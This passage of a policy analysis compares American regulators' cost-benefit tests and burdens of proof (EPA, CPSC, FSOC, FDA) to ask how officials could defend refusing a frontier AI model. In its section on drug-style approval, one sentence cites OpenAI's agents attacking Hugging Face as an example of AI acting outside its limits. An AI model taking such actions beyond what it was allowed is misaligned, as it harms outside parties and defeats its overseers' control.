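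### What a defensible refusal contains

No statute or court has said what a written refusal of a frontier model must contain. These rulings suggest that a regulator that carries the burden of proof and has no reliable probability estimate should include the following.

1. The finding that the statute requires, in the statute's own terms, with each step from the model's ability to the harm. For the invented model, officials would explain why help with one laboratory procedure matters, what else an attacker would need, and how an attack could harm more than 50 people.
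2. The test results and their limits, including results that favour the developer. Officials would report the trial's wide margin of error and say why they acted before a larger one.
3. The reason there is no probability. Officials should name the missing input, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack, and the methods they tried. They can add a break-even figure if they explain why a reduction of that size is plausible.
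4. A comparison with models already on sale, showing what extra danger this one creates and why officials singled it out.
5. The cost to users and to the developer, with the same assumptions about substitutes on both sides. If the statute excludes cost, officials should say so and cite the words that exclude it.
6. The milder measures they considered, including the developer's own safeguards, and why these would not be enough.
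7. Any departure from earlier guidance or from expert advice, with reasons.
8. The date on which the refusal ends, or the evidence that would lead officials to lift it.

A regulator could write a much shorter justification under a licensing law that puts the burden of proof on developers. It would mainly have to identify what the developer failed to show, though it should still respond to the developer's evidence and proposed safeguards.

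More analysis does not always make a refusal easier to defend in court. Every estimate gives the developer's economists something to attack, and the SEC lost partly because its figures and predictions were inconsistent. Officials who cannot defend a number do better to explain why they have none, as the nuclear commission did.

Speed is the harder problem, since the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary 45 days between a provisional order and a final one. Officials could prepare some material before any emergency, such as a method for estimating lost benefits, a list of comparable models and a standard set of milder measures. They could then spend the 45 days testing the model and hearing the developer's reply, which they cannot do in advance.

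## Regulators that had to prove net benefit, and one that does not

The effect of a cost test depends on court rulings, but also on how often officials try to restrict something and what they do after a defeat. Three American regulators have had to justify restrictions against their cost for at least part of their history: the EPA for toxic chemicals, the Consumer Product Safety Commission for household goods, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council for financial companies whose failure could cause a crisis. The FDA decides on new drugs without an economic test.

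### The asbestos ban and the 1976 chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it presented an "unreasonable risk". The agency had to weigh the harm to health against the chemical's usefulness and the economic effects of a restriction, then use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The EPA had the burden of proof, and judges had to set aside a rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the usual one for arbitrariness.

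The EPA made asbestos its test case because scientists had long agreed that the fibre causes cancer. It started work in 1979 and banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future lives, and would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes, or $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

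Manufacturers sued over the EPA's asbestos ban, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) three Fifth Circuit judges unanimously struck down most of it. They looked at each product separately. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the ban would have saved, at a much lower cost, and the judges were tempted to uphold that part. They refused because the EPA had not studied whether replacement brakes would cause more road deaths, although engineers it had commissioned had raised the possibility.

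The judges also objected that the EPA had compared a total ban only with no new regulation at all. They said it should have started with the least burdensome option, such as warning labels, and moved to stricter ones only until it found one that was adequate. A ban therefore required more proof than any other measure. If an AI law copied this wording, an official who wanted to withdraw a model would have to show that monitoring, vetted access and stronger safeguards would each be inadequate.

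The court's holding on unquantified benefits is the one that matters most for frontier models. The EPA had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and had cited lives saved after that as an unquantified benefit. The court held that such benefits can tip the balance in close cases but are not a "trump card" that justifies any cost. A refusal that forgoes $300 million will not look like a close case if officials cannot quantify the danger it would prevent.

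The EPA had used its power sparingly even before 1991. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted five existing chemicals that the agency had restricted since 1976, including asbestos and PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals that Congress had singled out in the Act itself. After the ruling, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), EPA officials told the GAO that they most likely would not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions under that part of the law again. The next ban on an existing chemical came in 2019, 28 years after the ruling, and covered only the chemical's use in consumer paint strippers.

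The EPA was far more active with chemicals that were not yet on sale. A company had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, and the agency could restrict it if information was lacking and the chemical *might* present an unreasonable risk. By 2005 the auditors had counted more than 3,500 new chemicals, out of about 32,000 reviewed, for which the EPA had acted to reduce the risks. The results were often conditions on use or withdrawals by the company, which are milder than a ban. Still, the EPA acted against thousands of new chemicals, compared with five that were already on sale. With new chemicals, officials needed less proof and no customers yet depended on the product.

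### Did the cost test sink the ban?

Rothschild went through the EPA's internal records and concluded that most reformers were wrong to blame the cost test for the asbestos defeat. Much of the ten-year delay came from the White House budget office, OMB, which held up the ban after lobbying by the asbestos industry and made the EPA refer the matter to OSHA. The EPA then weakened its own case by leaving out risks to the general population and some known diseases, and by assuming that protective equipment would shield workers, against the advice of many of its experts. Its officials also refused on principle to put a money value on the lives saved. By Rothschild's account, the standard values of the time would have shown that preventing even the few deaths the agency counted was worth more than the ban cost.

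Her evidence is good reason to doubt that a cost test makes refusal impossible, but it is less reassuring for a danger without a track record. The EPA could have counted more deaths because, by the low estimates she cites, asbestos had already killed at least 300,000 Americans over the century. Her history also shows that a cost test can matter before any judge applies it. The test gave the EPA's opponents in the White House a respectable reason for delay, and it led officials who disliked the method to do it badly.

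Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 so that the EPA may no longer consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency considers cost only afterwards, when it chooses how to control the risk, and it no longer has to find the least burdensome measure. Democrats had made removing cost from the risk finding their priority, and in exchange accepted that federal findings would preempt many state restrictions. Rothschild thinks they would have done better to put the burden of proof on industry, as European chemicals law does. Congress could face a similar trade over frontier AI, where preemption of state law is also part of the negotiation.

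### The methylene chloride ruling of 2026

The new procedure led to more rules. In 2024 alone the EPA restricted five existing chemicals, as many as in the whole period before the asbestos ruling. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, the Act obliges the EPA to propose rules for fourteen more. The law firm's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* reports that until 2026 no court had issued a decision on a rule that followed the risk evaluation required by the 2016 amendments.

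On 15 September, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit unanimously struck down the whole of the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint stripping and manufacturing. The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

The judges no longer had a cost test to apply to the risk finding, so they examined the finding itself. The EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, but the judges held that the law requires a finding for each use. The agency had assumed that workers did not use protective equipment properly, although companies had submitted evidence that they did. It based its short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 125, on a single study of twelve people. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management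 Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the court found that the law does not authorise "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle". The court added that judges need not defer to the agency on the meaning of "unreasonable risk", because it is a legal standard.

*The East Fork Decision*, a lawyer's summary (Bergeson, 2026), concludes that, in practice, the EPA cannot dismiss evidence in its own record without a robust justification. Removing cost from the risk finding therefore did not free the agency to act on weak evidence. Cost still counted in the court's last objections, which concerned the bans themselves. The court held that a ban had to be necessary to remove an actual unreasonable risk, and that the EPA had not seriously considered technically and economically feasible alternatives.

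A regulator of frontier models would struggle to make a finding on each use. A solvent may have 53 known uses, but nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model, and the same abilities may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. If an AI statute referred to the risks of a model's "uses", a developer could ask officials to prove the danger of each use they wanted to restrict and to leave the rest alone. A statute that refers to the model, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency power does, avoids most of this argument.

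Politics may have contributed to the defeat. At the hearing in June 2025, the judges questioned policies that the EPA, by then under President Trump, had chosen not to defend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). The same administration did defend a Biden-era decision to designate two "forever chemicals" as hazardous substances, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in August 2026 (Borst 2026, *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule*). Industry groups had attacked the cost-benefit analysis and the EPA's choice to act despite uncertain costs, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*. The court required a serious and real risk, not a hypothetical one, and the EPA had an extensive scientific record, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The ruling shows that a regulator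 can survive a challenge to its economics when the evidence of harm is strong and the government defends the rule.

Courts can also find that a restriction is too weak. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent back the EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency had not justified leaving out exposure through waste, wastewater and sewage sludge (Beveridge & Diamond, *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend to …*).

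In another chemicals case, the EPA ordered Inhance Technologies in 2023 to stop a plastics treatment that created harmful by-products. The agency relied on its power over "new" uses, which needs no full cost-benefit analysis, although Inhance had used the process since 1983. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit voided the orders as an unlawful way round the analysis that the Act requires for existing uses (Mondaq, *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case*). An agency with two powers over the same product therefore can't always choose the one with the lighter burden. If Congress gave the Commerce Department a general power over AI with a cost test attached, a developer might use this reasoning to challenge an emergency order over a long-known risk.

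### Consumer products under the 1981 test

The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to balance risk against cost before Congress spelled out how. Its original 1972 law covered "unreasonable" risks. Courts held that this word required weighing the severity and likelihood of injury against the burden on makers and consumers, as the Fifth Circuit recalled in the asbestos case. The commission's early standards included ones for lawnmowers and swimming-pool slides.

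In 1981 Congress made the test explicit. Before issuing a safety standard or a ban, the commission must find that the expected benefits bear "a reasonable relationship" to the costs and that the measure is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. It must rely on a voluntary industry standard instead if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies would probably follow it. A regulator under such a law has to prove both that its action is worthwhile and that a voluntary standard is not enough.

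The commission lost an early case under these rules. In 1982 it banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that released formaldehyde into homes, after estimating that it could cause up to 51 extra cancers for every million people exposed. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban the next year in *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC*. Many of the formaldehyde measurements came from homes whose occupants had complained, and the cancer estimate rested on one experiment with about 240 rats, which the judges thought too small for such a precise estimate. A developer would make the same objection to a single trial with a few dozen novices.

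After that defeat the commission relied mostly on voluntary standards. Robert Adler, one of its members, later counted nine mandatory standards in about thirty years under the 1981 procedure. Voluntary standards are often effective, so that count understates how much safer products became. But companies negotiate voluntary standards knowing that the commission will find it hard to impose anything stricter.

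The commission's record on infant products is the best evidence that the procedure itself slowed it down. In 2008, after a series of recalls of dangerous toys and cribs, Congress told it to make the voluntary standards for cribs, strollers and similar products mandatory, and stricter where that would further reduce injuries. The commission did not have to make the cost findings, and it has since issued more than twenty such standards. Congress also set deadlines, supplied more money and let the commission start from texts the industry had already written, so the missing cost test explains only part of the difference.

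Under the ordinary procedure, courts continued to reject rules because of their economic analysis. In 2014 the commission restricted small, powerful magnets that can tear a child's intestines if swallowed. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2016 because the cost-benefit analysis was incomplete, and the commission did not replace it until 2022. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023), the D.C. Circuit overturned a rule on the cords of custom-made blinds, which can strangle young children. It found that the commission had withheld data that the public should have been able to comment on, made mistakes in its cost-benefit analysis and set an arbitrary starting date. The analysis failed even though the harm was frequent, well recorded and easy to understand. About nine young children a year were dying in the cords of window coverings of all kinds. The industry's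 own stricter standard for custom blinds took effect in 2024.

The commission can order a company to recall a product that presents a "substantial product hazard", and the law expressly excuses it from comparing the costs and benefits of doing so. Congress thus imposed a strict cost-benefit test on rules for whole classes of product but exempted decisions about particular products, and an AI law could do the same. Companies agree to several hundred recalls a year, mostly without an order. A contested recall can still take years, because the company is entitled to a formal hearing at which the commission has to prove the hazard.

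### MetLife and the likelihood of a financial crisis

Financial stability is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because financial crises are rare, their losses are enormous, and past crises are a poor guide to which company will cause the next. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council may place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if distress at the company "could pose a threat" to American financial stability. Supervision restricts the company but does not close it. The statute lists ten factors for the council to consider, along with any other "risk-related" factors it deems "appropriate", and does not mention cost.

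The council designated GE Capital and the insurers AIG and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned its designation, even though the standard of review was deferential to the council.

The judge faulted the council for promising in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, then assuming MetLife's distress without explaining the change. The council had also described how MetLife's collapse might spread without estimating the losses to other firms. Citing *Michigan v. EPA*, the judge held that "appropriate" required the council to consider what supervision would cost MetLife, even though the decision concerned a single company and the statute had no cost test. She added that heavy costs could themselves make the company weaker.

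The council could have attempted a break-even calculation. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2013 that the lost output from a crisis like that of 2008 could exceed $10 trillion, which equals the loss from a million deaths valued at $10 million each. At a hypothetical cost to MetLife and its customers of $1 billion a year, supervision would have broken even if it lowered the yearly chance of such a crisis by 1 in 10,000. The council would still have had to show that supervising MetLife lowered the chance by that much, and no data could settle whether it did.

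The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under President Trump. By then the council had released AIG, and GE Capital had sold most of its lending business to escape supervision. In October 2018 the council released Prudential, the last company on its list. Only after that did it adopt its own cost test, in guidance issued in December 2019. The guidance said the council would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, and that it would assess how likely the company was to fall into distress. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a rule requiring officials to estimate the probability of catastrophe before they act.

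The Biden administration removed both requirements in November 2023. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, had called the 2019 steps inappropriate hurdles and said that designating a company under them could take six years. The council still designated no companies in the fourteen months before President Trump returned to office, and none in 2025. In December 2025 Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, gave the council a new emphasis on economic growth and on financial rules that impose undue burdens.

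This record has more than one possible explanation. The 2016 ruling undid one restriction and probably discouraged others. But the list was already empty when the 2019 test was introduced, and it stayed empty after the test was removed. Designations may also have achieved their purpose without staying in place, since GE Capital shrank to end its designation. The council never applied the 2019 test to a designation, so its history cannot show whether a duty to estimate likelihood would have blocked one.

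### Drug approval without an economic test

For new drugs, the burden of proof falls on the company instead. It must show that a drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence", from well-controlled trials, that it works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits to patients against its risks to them, but it does not count the company's lost sales or the drug's price, and need not estimate what a refusal would cost the economy. The White House does not review the costs and benefits of an approval or refusal either, because each decision concerns one product.

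The FDA often refuses new drugs at first. In 2014, FDA researchers reported in *JAMA* on 302 applications for new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved 151 of them, or half, at the first attempt. Many of the others returned with more data or a better choice of dose, and 222 were eventually approved. Companies also abandon many drugs before applying because early trials fail. Under such a system, an AI developer's own tests would largely determine whether its model was approved.

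This arrangement took decades and several disasters to build. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the 1906 drug law let the government act only after a product was on sale. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The government could seize it mainly because the maker had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. The next year Congress required proof of safety before sale, and in 1962 it added proof of effectiveness. The June 2026 order against Anthropic resembled the elixir seizure in that officials used the law they had because none fitted the danger they feared.

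The FDA finds it much harder to remove a drug than to refuse one. In 2019 a large trial found that Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, did not work. The agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but it stayed on sale until April 2023 while the company contested the decision. The law also allows the health secretary to suspend a drug at once as an "imminent hazard", much as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would for a model. A secretary has used that power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Neither power has a cost test, but patients, doctors and the company already relied on the products, and that was enough to make them hard to remove.

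### Whether drug-style approval would suit frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell call the system for drugs "approval regulation", which they define as compulsory testing combined with an official veto that depends on the test results. The veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, and the tests give officials a basis for their decision. A company that expects to seek approval for its next product also has good reason not to mislead the regulator about its current one.

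The two researchers argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. A drug is a specific molecule, whereas customers can alter a model after its release, and it is unclear how much change makes a new model. Officials know which firms test drugs and can observe the trials. Most important, toxicologists know what to look for, so they can measure liver damage in thousands of patients and estimate how often it occurs. Frontier AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and testers who deliberately attack a model tend to look for dangers they have already imagined.

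A veto on sales also comes too late to prevent some harms. A failed drug does no harm if it is never sold, but an unreleased AI model can be stolen or can act outside its limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether officials should approve large training runs as well as releases. They note that the computing power these runs need could make them visible to a regulator, but that developers might move to countries with lighter rules.

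These objections affect the burden of proof as much as the design of the agency. If the law required a developer to prove that its model would never contribute to a catastrophe, no developer could do so, and the regulator would have to refuse every model or stop applying the rule. Drug regulators solved a milder version of this problem with stand-in measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, which trials can observe sooner than whether patients live longer. A limit on how much a model may help novices with a laboratory procedure would be a similar stand-in. Its value depends on whether it tracks the harm, and for AI nobody has decades of results to check it against.

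Companies can also fail to complete required tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI developer with a model already on sale would have as little reason to hurry. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. They expect that lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and test results, could build the knowledge it needs, though they concede that a catastrophe might happen first.

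The table sets the legal tests beside the records.

| Regulator and period | Legal test | Who has to prove it | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | Unreasonable risk, weighed against cost, with the least burdensome measure | EPA | Restricted five chemicals before 1991, none for the rest of the period |
| EPA, existing chemicals, since 2016 | Unreasonable risk without regard to cost; cost considered in choosing the measure | EPA | Restricted five chemicals in 2024; a court struck down one of those rules in 2026 |
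| Product safety commission, since 1981 | Benefits in reasonable relation to costs; voluntary standards inadequate | Commission | Nine mandatory standards in about thirty years |
| Product safety commission, infant products, since 2008 | Stricter standard if it would further reduce injuries | No cost finding needed | More than twenty standards |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Threat to financial stability; cost added by a judge in 2016 and by guidance from 2019 to 2023 | Council | Four companies designated in 2013 and 2014, none from 2015 to 2025 |
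| FDA, new drugs | Safety and effectiveness, with no economic test | Maker | Refused half of 302 applications at the first attempt |

### Politics, money, lobbying and weak evidence

The table is consistent with cost tests discouraging refusals, but other possible causes changed at the same times. Legislators tend to impose cost tests when they want less regulation, and they also pursue that goal in other ways. Congress added the 1981 test for consumer products in a budget law during the first year of the Reagan administration, when the commission also began to lose staff. The commission had nearly 1,000 employees in 1980 and about 400 by 2007, so it would probably have issued fewer standards under any legal test. The 2008 reform increased the commission's funding and loosened the test at the same time. Political control can matter more than either funding or the legal test. In 2025 President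 Trump removed three of the commission's members, which changed what it could decide without any change to the law on costs.

The effect of industry pressure is harder to separate from the effect of the tests, because companies can use a cost test to press their case. The asbestos companies lobbied the White House office that reviewed the economics. Without the test, they would have had the same money and allies, but their objections would have had less legal weight. Drug companies are powerful too, and the FDA still refuses their products, partly because a company that stalls the process delays its own sales.

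Weak evidence fully explains some of the defeats. A regulator that relies on 240 rats or twelve volunteers may deserve to lose, and a court could have reached the same result without any cost test, as *East Fork* came close to showing. But the asbestos ban shows that strong evidence of harm is not enough if officials leave out most of it.

Comparisons within a single agency are more informative than those between agencies, because the staff and the politics differ less. The pattern is similar in all three agencies. The EPA restricted new chemicals far more often than existing ones, the product safety commission issued standards for infant products faster than for others, and the FDA refuses drugs more easily than it withdraws them. But at least two things changed in each pair. New chemicals needed less proof and had no users, standards for infant products had deadlines and required no cost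 findings, and withdrawing a drug takes away something patients already use. No cost test applies to either refusing or withdrawing a drug, so a product's presence on the market evidently makes it harder to regulate even without one.

None of these records can isolate the effect of a cost test on a regulator that has no probability estimate for a catastrophe. All four regulators are American, and each carried the burden of proof in almost every case where it also faced a cost test. A cost test doesn't have to put that burden on the regulator. Under British safety law, the operator must prove that the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. The counts also leave out restrictions that officials considered and dropped, which are the decisions a cost test would affect most.

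More refusals do not necessarily mean better decisions. The FDA's system delayed some useful drugs, and the 148 or 202 lives saved in the EPA's asbestos estimate were a small fraction of the deaths from past exposure. The voluntary standard on window blinds did much of what the overturned rule had tried to do. A company has a reason to agree to such a standard when the likely alternative is a mandatory one or many lawsuits. A frontier developer would have the same reason only if officials could credibly threaten to refuse its model.
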